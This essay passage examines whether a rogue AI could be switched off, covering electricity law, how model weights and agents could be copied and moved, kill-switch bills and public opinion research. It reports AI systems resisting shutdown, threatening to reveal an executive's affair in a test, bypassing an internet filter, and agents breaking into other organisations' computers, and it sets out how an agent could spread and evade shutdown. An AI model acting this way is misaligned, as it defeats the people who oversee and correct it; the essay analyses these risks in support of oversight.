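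Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the federal government emergency authority over electricity. *The President and the Power Grid*, a law review article, describes it as the authority to order the "temporary" connection of power plants or transmission lines during a war or emergency. The Energy Department has used it to keep the Campbell power plant in Michigan open after regulators had decided that customers didn't need the plant. Using it to cut off a customer's electricity would be almost the opposite.

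Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) adds that nobody wrote these laws for a case in which events inside one building could threaten people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order to disconnect a data centre, but by then the agent might have copied itself elsewhere. The NAACP's lawsuit shows how slow ordinary litigation is. It began in April 2026, and by the end of October the judge had refused to dismiss it but had not ruled on the request for a preliminary injunction. Judges can act much faster in an emergency, but an order to disconnect an AI would still have to take effect before the agent copied itself.

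The headline makes the finding sound broader than it is. Colgan and colleagues ask whether officials could force a power cut when the companies won't cooperate. They don't claim that a willing operator would have trouble. No court has ruled on the question, and the lead author is a political scientist, so lawyers may yet find legal authority that the white paper dismisses.

The white paper covers only American authority and leaves out international coordination and controls built into the model. It also assumes that the agent can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere, though Colgan and colleagues accept that this isn't true of all agents. If an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order, they write, "pulling the plug is unlikely to work".

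### What else makes a system hard to stop

Electricity law is only one obstacle. The forum essay *Can't we just unplug it?* uses the word "un-unpluggability" for whatever makes a system hard to stop, and names six such properties. It also suggests remedies, most of which don't involve electricity.

| Property | What it means | What the essay suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system becomes powerful before anyone can react | Build cautiously; quicker ways to shut down servers would help a little |
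| Imperceptibility | People miss its growing power or its harmful aims | Develop tools for inspecting models, or use only explainable ones for important work |
| Robustness | No single failure stops it | No clear remedy |
| Dependence | Other valuable things rely on it | Avoid relying on unproven systems, and plan how to cope without them |
| Defence | It can protect itself, for instance by hacking, propaganda or legal rights | Improve security wherever people keep weapons, and keep fewer of them |
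| Expansionism | It grows or makes copies of itself | License and monitor computing power, though this may come too late |

The essay says that a system with enough of any one of these properties can be very hard to stop, and it mainly advises against building systems that have them. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because customers pay for some of these properties, including the robustness that a data centre's batteries and generators provide.

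Rapidity and imperceptibility both make it hard to notice a loss of control in time. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for RAND, an American research organisation, found that governments and companies were poorly prepared for these problems. The Brown white paper takes its definition of loss of control from this report. The report says that detection relies on tests before release and on developers monitoring their own models, with little independent checking. The industry has no clear threshold for treating an incident as an emergency, so people could still be arguing about whether to act while the agent is spreading.

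Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects the danger. They recommend that governments track computing resources, and that developers prepare rapid, flexible ways to contain a system and rehearse deciding when to use them. Even if officials never cut off a building, these preparations would help people know which one they would have to cut off.

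Another RAND project, *Infinite Potential*, tested how officials might respond to a worldwide cyber-attack by rogue AI agents. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council and had to advise the president. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind the attack. Until they knew that, they couldn't know whom to ask to switch anything off. Hugging Face was in the same position in July 2026.

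### Copies of a model with published weights

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the places able to run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those able to create it.

The size of a model depends mainly on its number of parameters, which are the individual numbers in its weights. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable hard drive. To run at a useful speed, the model has to be loaded into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI calculations. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them have 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the weights with a little left over for the calculation. One server usually holds eight accelerators, and a few people could lift it into a van.

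The Chinese company Moonshot AI published one such model, Kimi K2, in July 2025. It has about a trillion parameters. A server with eight H200s draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full power, about as much as an electric shower. A gigawatt would be enough for 100,000 of these servers, ignoring cooling. Watching the grid for enormous new customers might therefore reveal a site for training new models, but not somebody running one copy in an office.

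Storing the parameters less precisely makes the model even smaller. At half a byte each, the same trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes and fit in four accelerators, usually with some loss of quality. A model with 8 billion parameters at one byte each needs about 8 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop, but it is much less capable.

After publishing a model's weights, the developer can delete its own copy and ask websites to take down theirs, but it can't delete the copies that people have already downloaded. Cutting the power doesn't erase a copy stored on a hard drive. Somani and colleagues add that people can modify open models with little oversight, which makes dangerous behaviour harder to detect.

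Most people who download a published model use it for ordinary work, and each of them can turn off their own computer. But if somebody discovers that a model is dangerous after thousands of people have copied it, stopping it would require all of them to cooperate, including any who downloaded it to do harm.

Weights that a company keeps secret are safer, but a thief or an agent might copy them. Copying a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about two and a quarter hours, probably less time than officials would need to get a court order. At 10 megabits per second, it would take more than nine days. A company can therefore gain a lot of time by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which Anthropic said in May 2025 it had begun to do.

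### How far the comparison with worms goes

Conficker, a computer worm that appeared in November 2008, shows how hard it can be to get rid of software once it has spread. It infected millions of computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month before the worm appeared, but many people hadn't installed it.

Conficker also had something like an off switch. Every day the worm generated a list of 250 web addresses where it might find new instructions, and a group of companies and researchers registered the addresses before its makers could use them. The makers then released a version that generated 50,000 a day. The group still did well at cutting the worm off from its makers, but it couldn't clean all the infected computers, because they belonged to people around the world, most of whom didn't know there was a problem. Microsoft was still finding Conficker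 on 1.7 million computers at the end of 2011.

A large model couldn't spread the way Conficker did. Conficker's program was well under a megabyte, and a trillion-parameter model is more than a million times larger. The worm also ran on almost any Windows computer that lacked the security patch, while the model needs a server that costs as much as a house in many places. Owners of such servers usually want to use them, so they would probably notice if someone else did. An AI could try to divide a model among many hijacked home computers, but they would have to exchange data constantly over slow connections, so the model would take a long time to answer.

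People download open-weight models on purpose, so the weights spread more easily than a worm like Conficker, which had to break into each computer. The developer also has no equivalent of Microsoft's repair, since it can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

The comparison works better for an agent than for the model behind it. An agent's own files, such as its instructions, notes and passwords, may take up only a few megabytes. An old laptop could store them and send requests to a model in a distant data centre. This may be why Colgan and colleagues write that some agents "seem to be able to transfer rapidly to almost any device". But the agent can't do much without a model. If only one company runs that model, the company can stop answering the agent's requests, however many laptops have copies of its files. If the model's weights are public, the agent may be able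 to use a copy run by another company or on a server that somebody has rented for it.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what a government might do if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. The options are to explode a nuclear weapon far above the ground, creating a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse that disables electronics below, to shut down the internet everywhere, or to deploy specialised AI tools against the rogue system. Vermeer chose options that one country could, in principle, carry out quickly and alone. An electromagnetic pulse would affect hospital servers as well as those running the rogue AI, so anybody considering it would need to be very sure that the alternative was worse.

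### The case for the off switch

The largest models are among the least portable software because they need many expensive accelerators, along with enough electricity and cooling. Companies are struggling to get enough of these themselves. The Vanguard USA cites a report that buyers may wait more than five years for some large gas turbines. An agent that lost its data centre couldn't build another, so it would have to find spare computers and take control of them without their owners noticing.

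The companies that run the most capable models know which buildings they are using, and so do the utilities that bill them. Idaho National Laboratory notes that the biggest sites tend to cluster in a few favourable areas, which makes them easier to find and watch. A government could compile a fairly good list of the most important data centres from public records.

Backup power keeps a data centre running when the grid fails, but it is much less of an obstacle to an operator inside the building. The operator can shut down the servers through software, disconnect the network cables or switch off the circuits that feed the computers. Many computer rooms also have an emergency power-off button so that firefighters can disconnect the batteries as well as the mains.

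Operators would normally try to shut a system down with software first, because that is faster and more precise than physical means. A large model may run on many machines at once, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI is trying to fully automate its shutdown procedures for severe problems. The German broadcaster DW explains that the "kill switch" American legislators have proposed would also work mainly through software.

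Software controls can fail if an agent has taken over the computers that run them. This risk is more than theoretical, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face also took control of some of OpenAI's research computers. A person can trip a circuit breaker without relying on those computers, which is a good reason to keep manual controls even if nobody expects to use them.

Switching off the computers will stop an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

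- The people trying to stop it know every site where it is running.
- Someone with access to each site cooperates, or the police can get in.
- They can turn off the batteries and generators as well as the grid supply.
- The controls they use don't depend on computers that the system has taken over.
- Nobody else has both a copy of the weights and the hardware to run it.
- They finish before the agent can move its files and find another model to use.

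A closed model in its developer's own data centres probably meets these conditions today, if the developer has protected the weights and notices the problem. The agent in the Brown white paper doesn't, at least at first, because the firm running it doesn't know anything is wrong. If the firm found out and called the data centre, the staff could turn off the agent's servers that afternoon. With an open-weight model, the police could seize one criminal's server, but copies of the model on other people's servers would keep running.

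The hardware condition may become harder to meet. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from smaller models, and accelerators are gaining memory. Several years from now, a model as capable as one that needs a whole data centre today may need only a few servers, though the largest new models will probably still need big, conspicuous buildings.

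## Would anyone decide to pull the plug, and can a law make them?

An off switch only works if somebody decides to use it, and that person usually has to decide before anyone can be sure the danger is real. AI companies stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026, but they chose what to stop and for how long. Several American legislators want the law to settle at least some of these decisions in advance.

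### What a false alarm costs

Suppose an engineer at an AI company sees signs that one of its agents may be attacking other firms' computers. Shutting the model down would cost $10 million in lost business. If the attack is real, a shutdown would prevent $1 billion of damage. For society as a whole, shutting down is worth it on average if the chance of a real attack is above 1% ($10 million divided by $1 billion).

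The company may expect to pay for only 5% of the damage, because the rest falls on strangers. A real attack would then cost it $50 million, and it would do better by waiting unless the chance of a real attack is above 20%. These numbers are invented, but the LessWrong post *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* makes the same point in general terms: a catastrophe would hurt everyone, while the profits from keeping a system running go mostly to its developer and customers. Making companies liable for what their agents do would narrow the gap between their costs and the total damage, at least for harm they could afford to pay for.

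Even an engineer who cared only about society would find it hard to keep applying a 1% threshold. Of every 100 shutdowns at exactly that level of suspicion, about 99 would be unnecessary, and after the first few, colleagues would probably stop taking the alarms seriously. A shutdown that prevents a disaster can also look like a false alarm, since nothing happens afterwards. Employees who expect blame for a needless shutdown and little credit for a necessary one have good reason to wait for more evidence.

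People in other industries have hesitated in this way. When the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in July 1988, a connected platform, Claymore, kept pumping oil for most of an hour, which helped feed the fire. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that Claymore's manager had been reluctant to stop production, although he knew Piper Alpha was burning.

### Revenue, rivals and customers

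Shutting down a popular model costs its developer money right away, and some customers may switch to a rival and stay there. The developer may also suspect that the rival would keep its own model running despite the same warning signs.

Politicians reason similarly about countries. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* quotes Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman, arguing against a pause in AI development: "China's not going to stop". He also supports a kill switch for systems that go wrong. The two positions are compatible, because turning off one faulty model for a few days gives up much less of a lead than halting research. But a company in a close race might still worry about losing those few days.

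The more customers rely on a model, the harder it is to stop. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that a shutdown could disrupt critical services, and asks whether the supplier or the customer's head of IT should make the decision when the model is built into the customer's software. A customer that disconnects its own agent affects only itself, while the supplier can stop the model for everyone, including thousands of customers who have had no trouble with it. Each may therefore prefer that the other act.

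Some customers are attached to a model as well as dependent on it. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give GPT-4o back to paying subscribers.

The return of GPT-4o shows that user protests can reverse a routine product decision. OpenAI could give in easily because it hadn't claimed that the model was dangerous, and restoring it was cheap. It would presumably have been less accommodating if the model had been hacking into hospitals. But these users protested even though they had a newer model, and in an emergency a company would face similar complaints long before it could prove that the danger was real. OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users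 still chose it each day.

### A robot that asks to stay on

A machine might also talk people out of switching it off. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interaction partners from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people carried out tasks with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The experimenter then told each person they could switch it off if they liked. With about half of them, the robot begged not to be switched off and said it was scared.

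Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, and the others took longer to switch it off than people whose robot made no plea. Some of those who left it on felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its wishes. People hesitated longest when the robot had behaved like a machine before the plea. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had already formed.

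The experiment is weak evidence of how people would act in an emergency. Leaving the robot on would have done no harm, so people had no particular reason to refuse its request, yet 30 of the 43 still switched it off. An engineer watching an agent attack a company would have a strong reason to stop it, and would probably be looking at text on a screen rather than a small robot. The result is more relevant to people who regard a chatbot as a companion.

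A practical objection might work better on the engineer than an emotional one. An agent could claim, for example, that a hospital was relying on it and that the alarm was false. The engineer would have to check these claims while the agent kept running.

### When companies did stop

The events of July to September 2026 are the best evidence that companies will stop AI work that makes them money. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

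OpenAI also paused some internal work on Astra, its next flagship model, in early August. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company couldn't rule out a "critical" level of capability in Astra and stopped work that didn't meet its stricter controls. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

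In July, Anthropic found that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems. It then halted cyber-security tests run by outsiders. It also paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent bypassed a filter on its internet access during training and questioned another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead connected the pause with incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI set no fixed length for the pause and said it would resume training once it was confident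 it had additional safeguards.

At the end of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond what it was authorised to do.

These decisions were expensive for companies in a race, and they count against the view that no company would ever stop. But the companies mostly stopped training, testing and future releases. ChatGPT and Claude stayed available to the public, so no company had to cut off millions of customers. OpenAI also stopped its training only after the Hugging Face attack was over. The pauses are better evidence that companies will slow down after a scare than that one would switch off its main product within an hour because of an unconfirmed suspicion.

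### What voters want

The June 2026 poll suggests that a law requiring a guaranteed off switch for AI would be popular. In that poll, 86% of likely voters wanted such a switch and only 6% disagreed. Support was high among both Democrats (88%) and Republicans (83%), but lower among people aged 18 to 34 (74%).

The majority is large partly because of how the question was asked. According to AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the poll asked people to agree or disagree that "there should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems". The question didn't mention any drawbacks, explain how the switch would work or give an argument against it, and it came straight after two statements about losing control of AI. Elsewhere in the poll, proposals presented with arguments on both sides drew between 55% and 71% support. Those proposals were about other subjects, such as safety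 tests and export controls, but an off switch would probably lose some support if the question mentioned hospitals losing a service. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and the respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, though it weighted the results to match the electorate.

Asking for a guaranteed off switch doesn't show confidence that one exists. In the same poll, 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should deal with it, so at least 70% must have wanted the guarantee while still being worried about losing control.

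### What the laws and bills require

Four measures show how differently legislators have approached the off switch. None of them currently obliges an AI company to have one.

| Measure | Who must be able to stop what | Who decides to stop it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | Large AI companies must be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users or shut it down | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after a serious incident | In committee in late November 2026 |
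| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | Companies selling advanced models in the United States must give them a kill switch | The company | A senator blocked an attempt to fast-track it on 16 September 2026 |
| SB 1047, California | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train must be able to halt the training and every copy they control | The developer | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
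| Article 14, EU AI Act | Makers of "high-risk" AI systems must let the person overseeing one stop it safely | The person overseeing it, usually at the organisation using it | Law, but the duty starts in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others |

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would cover AI systems developed using more than $100 million of computing power, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before. These companies would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it.

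The secretary could order a shutdown after deciding that such an incident had occurred. One kind of incident is unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. Other kinds can occur before any damage, such as a system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor or obtaining its own weights without permission. The response has to be proportionate, so an order might only suspend certain accounts. The company itself would carry out the order, and the government would have no universal shutdown button, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

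Under the bill, a company that believes a shutdown order is a false alarm would have to obey it while contesting it. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill contains no compensation for a company that shuts down because of a mistake, which makes it easier for officials to order a shutdown as a precaution but also gives companies a reason to resist.

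After a hearing, a company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A model that brings in $7.3 billion a year earns that much in a day, and the leading developers' total revenue is several times higher. A company interested only in money might therefore prefer to pay the fine for a short time. But it would also risk a lawsuit from the attorney general and, if the danger were real, a ruined reputation.

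The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began during a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which agents on another company's servers had plainly left. But the other break-ins that companies and AISI reported that summer also happened during tests, so rewriting the exclusion would be safer than leaving the question to a court.

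The bill also wouldn't help much in the Brown white paper's scenario, in which a developer has no control over a medium-sized firm's agent. The developer couldn't carry out the order, and the firm would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it.

California's SB 1047 would have required AI developers to have an off switch before they began training a model, and to put in writing when they would use it. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run a model. The bill didn't give any official the power to order a shutdown directly, though the state's attorney general could have sued. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them, which he said could give the public a false sense of security. A year later, California passed a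 milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't require an off switch.

The European rule works on a smaller scale. It applies to AI systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, and the person overseeing one must be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or something similar. The wording allows for the possibility that stopping abruptly could do harm. The Act also requires the system's maker to help overseers stay aware that people tend to trust a machine's output too much. That tendency is another reason they might not press the button. The duty would have applied from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

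American officials may already have other ways to interrupt access to a model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Commerce Department export controls temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models in June 2026. Officials can therefore sometimes act without a new law, but blocking access doesn't switch a model off, since the company can still run it.

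### Will Congress pass one?

Republican senator John Kennedy tried to advance the Senate bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. The Senate never voted on the bill itself, so News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) makes the defeat sound larger than it was.

Lieu wants the House to pass his bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any unpassed bill lapses. That looks unlikely. In September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cited sources who thought only a different bill, by senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, had a chance before 2027. Lieu will be in a stronger position next year, because he joins the House Democratic leadership in January and his party won majorities in both chambers in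 November. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that it is still unclear what the new Congress will do about AI.

### The critics' objections

The two American bills differ most on who should make the decision. Kennedy wants companies, not "the federal government or any government", to control the switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). A company knows its own system best, and a government could misuse a switch, for instance against a company it disliked. But a shutdown would also lose the company revenue, so the company has the strongest reason to wait. Lieu's bill lets either the company or the government act, and it requires orders to be proportionate, which gives some protection against abuse.

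Paul objected that a broad requirement might reach AI throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. That is a reasonable question about a loosely worded bill, but a weaker objection to Lieu's, whose thresholds would exempt almost every doctor and software firm. A prescription service that relied on a large company's model would still stop if that model did.

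Other critics think an off switch would miss much of the danger. Marlin, quoted in Computer Weekly, raises three problems that also apply to "just unplug it": late detection ("the real bottleneck"), harm already done, and open or foreign copies beyond the reach of an American order. A law about developers can't solve all three, but it could still help with the most capable models, which mostly run on computers their developers control.

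Marlin also warns that the switch would become a target. Someone could steal control of it, hold it for ransom or forge a government order. Lieu's bill requires officials to verify that a company has obeyed an order, but doesn't specify how the company should check that the order is genuine. A company would need to settle this in advance, because it might not have much time to check.

Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today", like trying to shut down the internet everywhere. That is a fair criticism of a single switch for all AI, but neither bill proposes one. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the possibility that a clever model would disable its switch. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, thinks a switch is "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring, while Satya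 Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has endorsed human-controlled switches. The two proposals complement each other, since people can use monitoring to know when to use the switch.

Jim Sherlock, a security researcher, suggests in IT Brew giving agents passwords that expire after a set time. A person would then have to decide to let the agent continue, and if everybody hesitated, it would lose its access. Renewing the password could easily become a habit, though, especially if the agent had never caused trouble.

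### A weaker model in reserve

People might be quicker to stop a model if customers had something else to use. *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* proposes that developers pay in advance to build and test a weaker model or a non-AI replacement, so that stopping a dangerous model doesn't also stop the work it does.

In the post's main example, a company uses GPT-5 to watch for cyber-attacks, and OpenAI learns that copies of GPT-5 are plotting one. OpenAI tells its customers and immediately redirects their requests to GPT-4, with instructions adapted for the older model. The company puts human security experts on call, because GPT-4 will miss more. Once OpenAI has fixed the problem, it switches customers back to GPT-5. This fallback lowers the cost of a false alarm in the earlier calculation. If the shutdown cost $1 million instead of $10 million, the company in that calculation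 would do better to stop once the chance of a real attack passed 2%, rather than 20%.

Developers already roll back models to fix ordinary faults. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively, and restored the previous version within days. Lieu's bill would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider requiring companies to be able to move services to a backup or an earlier version.

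Days would be too long for some services. According to the post, a student can manage without an AI tutor for a while, but a few seconds without control of a self-driving car could be catastrophic. For services that can't be interrupted, somebody has to pay for idle computers with the replacement already loaded. The weaker model may also have the same fault. If criminals have found a way round GPT-5's safeguards, the same trick might work on GPT-4.

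The post's author, who had spent only about 15 hours on the idea, acknowledges that it could fail. It works mainly for models on servers that people control, and does much less about a model that has already escaped. It also needs an older model that is both trustworthy and good enough for the job. After five years of models that nobody fully trusts, the last reliable one might be several generations out of date, and a hospital that depends on a newer model might not want to go back to it.

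## Does hearing the counterarguments change people's minds?

People who read or hear a warning about AI tend to become slightly more worried, at least for the next few minutes. Nobody seems to have tested whether a good answer to "just unplug it" would change their minds. Such an experiment would explain why software needs no body to do harm, or why switching off one computer might not be enough, and then measure whether people still trust the off switch.

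The available evidence is less direct. Some surveys show that people who know more about AI worry more, but something else, such as education, could explain both the knowledge and the worry. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who reads a warning. Repeated polls can show that opinion changed after an event, but they can't show that the event caused the change.

### Do people who know more worry more?

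Hearing the counterarguments changed people's minds in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey. The pollster, Bryson Gillette, interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). They took a 16-question test on what AI could already do. Many knew that it can recommend films and can't feel emotions. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

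About a quarter of respondents got at least 12 answers right, and 15% got seven or fewer. Everyone also read a description of "superhuman AI" and judged possible reasons for and against developing it.

| Reason | High scorers who called it a good reason | Low scorers who did |
|---|---|---|
| For: solving major scientific challenges | 69% | 59% |
| For: creating abundance | 71% | 54% |
| Against: AI becoming impossible to control | 77% | 52% |
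| Against: potential human extinction | 79% | 48% |

The 25-point gap between high and low scorers on control might suggest that learning about AI makes people take loss of control more seriously. But high scorers were also more likely to accept most of the benefits as good reasons, perhaps because low scorers more often said they weren't sure, and this may explain part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because the two groups differed by 16 to 31 points on the six risks and by at most 17 on the six benefits.

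High scorers were also generally older, and more than half of them were college-educated, compared with about a fifth of the low scorers.

The scoring is also a problem, because the test partly measures the opinion it is supposed to explain. The institute and its pollster decided which answers were correct, and one correct answer was that AI can already act to avoid being shut down. Someone who believes this gets a point for knowledge and also has a reason to fear losing control of AI. The official answer was defensible, since some models had resisted shutdown in tests, but a sceptic who blamed those results on confusing instructions would have lost a point.

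The sponsor also has a stake in the results. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) treats them as "a clear mandate" for strong, independent oversight.

Among people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development of AI, close to the 39% of low scorers who did. But in March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The two surveys asked different questions, and people who think they know a lot may simply hold stronger views. In Quinnipiac's poll, those who claimed to know a great deal were also more likely to be unconcerned (21%) than those who claimed to know a good amount or just some (15% each).

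### What a warning does to its readers

Even a few headlines can have some effect. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and their opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

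The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, roughly as if one reader in four had raised their rating by one point and the rest had not changed theirs. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, which could have been due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of effects they were testing.

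Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as some critics claim. They found no consistent sign that it does. People worried more about present harms than about extinction, whatever they had read.

The ratings also give a little evidence about whether participants were relying on the off switch. Someone who relies on it might say that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe but unlikely to, because people would step in. Participants in the third experiment rated existential risks below present harms on capability as well as likelihood, so most of them probably weren't reasoning that way. This evidence is weak because the capability question mixed the two ideas by asking how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome.

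Only one of these experiments included a question about switching AI off. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues surveyed 815 Americans with no background in computer science before and after they read seven or eight pages about AI. Ninety-seven read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three publications, one of which described an Anthropic experiment in which Claude, facing shutdown in a simulated company, threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The others read neutral explanations of language models or of recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products.

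After reading the Doomsday packet, people were clearly more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and trusted safety testing less. The result for loss of control was inconclusive, partly because the researchers used different statements before and after. The earlier statements included the mild claim that people may rely too much on AI. One of the later statements was that once AI systems are advanced enough, people "may no longer be able to turn them off". Average agreement fell in every group, presumably because the later statements were harder to accept.

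The average fell least among the Doomsday readers, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale. It fell by 0.29 or 0.41 among people who had read about language models, depending on the version, and by about 0.7 among those who had read about recommendation systems. This suggests that the warning made people somewhat more worried about control than they would otherwise have been. But the two language-model versions differed only in wording and still produced results 0.12 points apart, so the 0.15-point difference between the Doomsday readers and the nearest other group is weak evidence. The average also combines three statements, so it doesn't show whether anybody changed their mind about the off switch.

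Hou and colleagues set out to study the effect of wording. One version of each neutral text used humanlike language, such as saying that models "think", and the other avoided it. The wording made no meaningful difference to readers' opinions. Critics such as Heidy Khlaaf object to calling AI autonomous, but this experiment suggests that reading such language in one session has little effect on opinions, though years of exposure might have a larger one.

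Field's reading experiment, which included a passage by Stuart Russell, was too small to show whether AI experts respond in the same way.

### An evening with the other side of the argument

Kestin and Soares (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

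About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

| How much people had already heard about the risk | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
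|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The arguments seem to persuade people who haven't heard them before, but the effect may fade. If it lasted, people who already knew the arguments well should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, but the two groups started at about the same level. Another explanation is that perhaps only unusually worried newcomers go to a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

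The study had no comparison group, and Soares, the speaker, was also a co-author. People who have just listened to someone for an hour may also feel they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The fall among experts came from only two people.

Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would go ahead "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This excluded part of the unplug reply, because anyone who expected the government to shut down a dangerous system had to ignore that possibility. The increase therefore shows that some people came to see unrestrained AI as more dangerous, but it doesn't show that they lost faith in anyone's ability to restrain it.

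### Do warnings of extinction put people off?

Some campaigners think extinction is the wrong subject, even if warnings about it can change opinions. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that three years of prominent warnings have failed to produce a public movement, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead.

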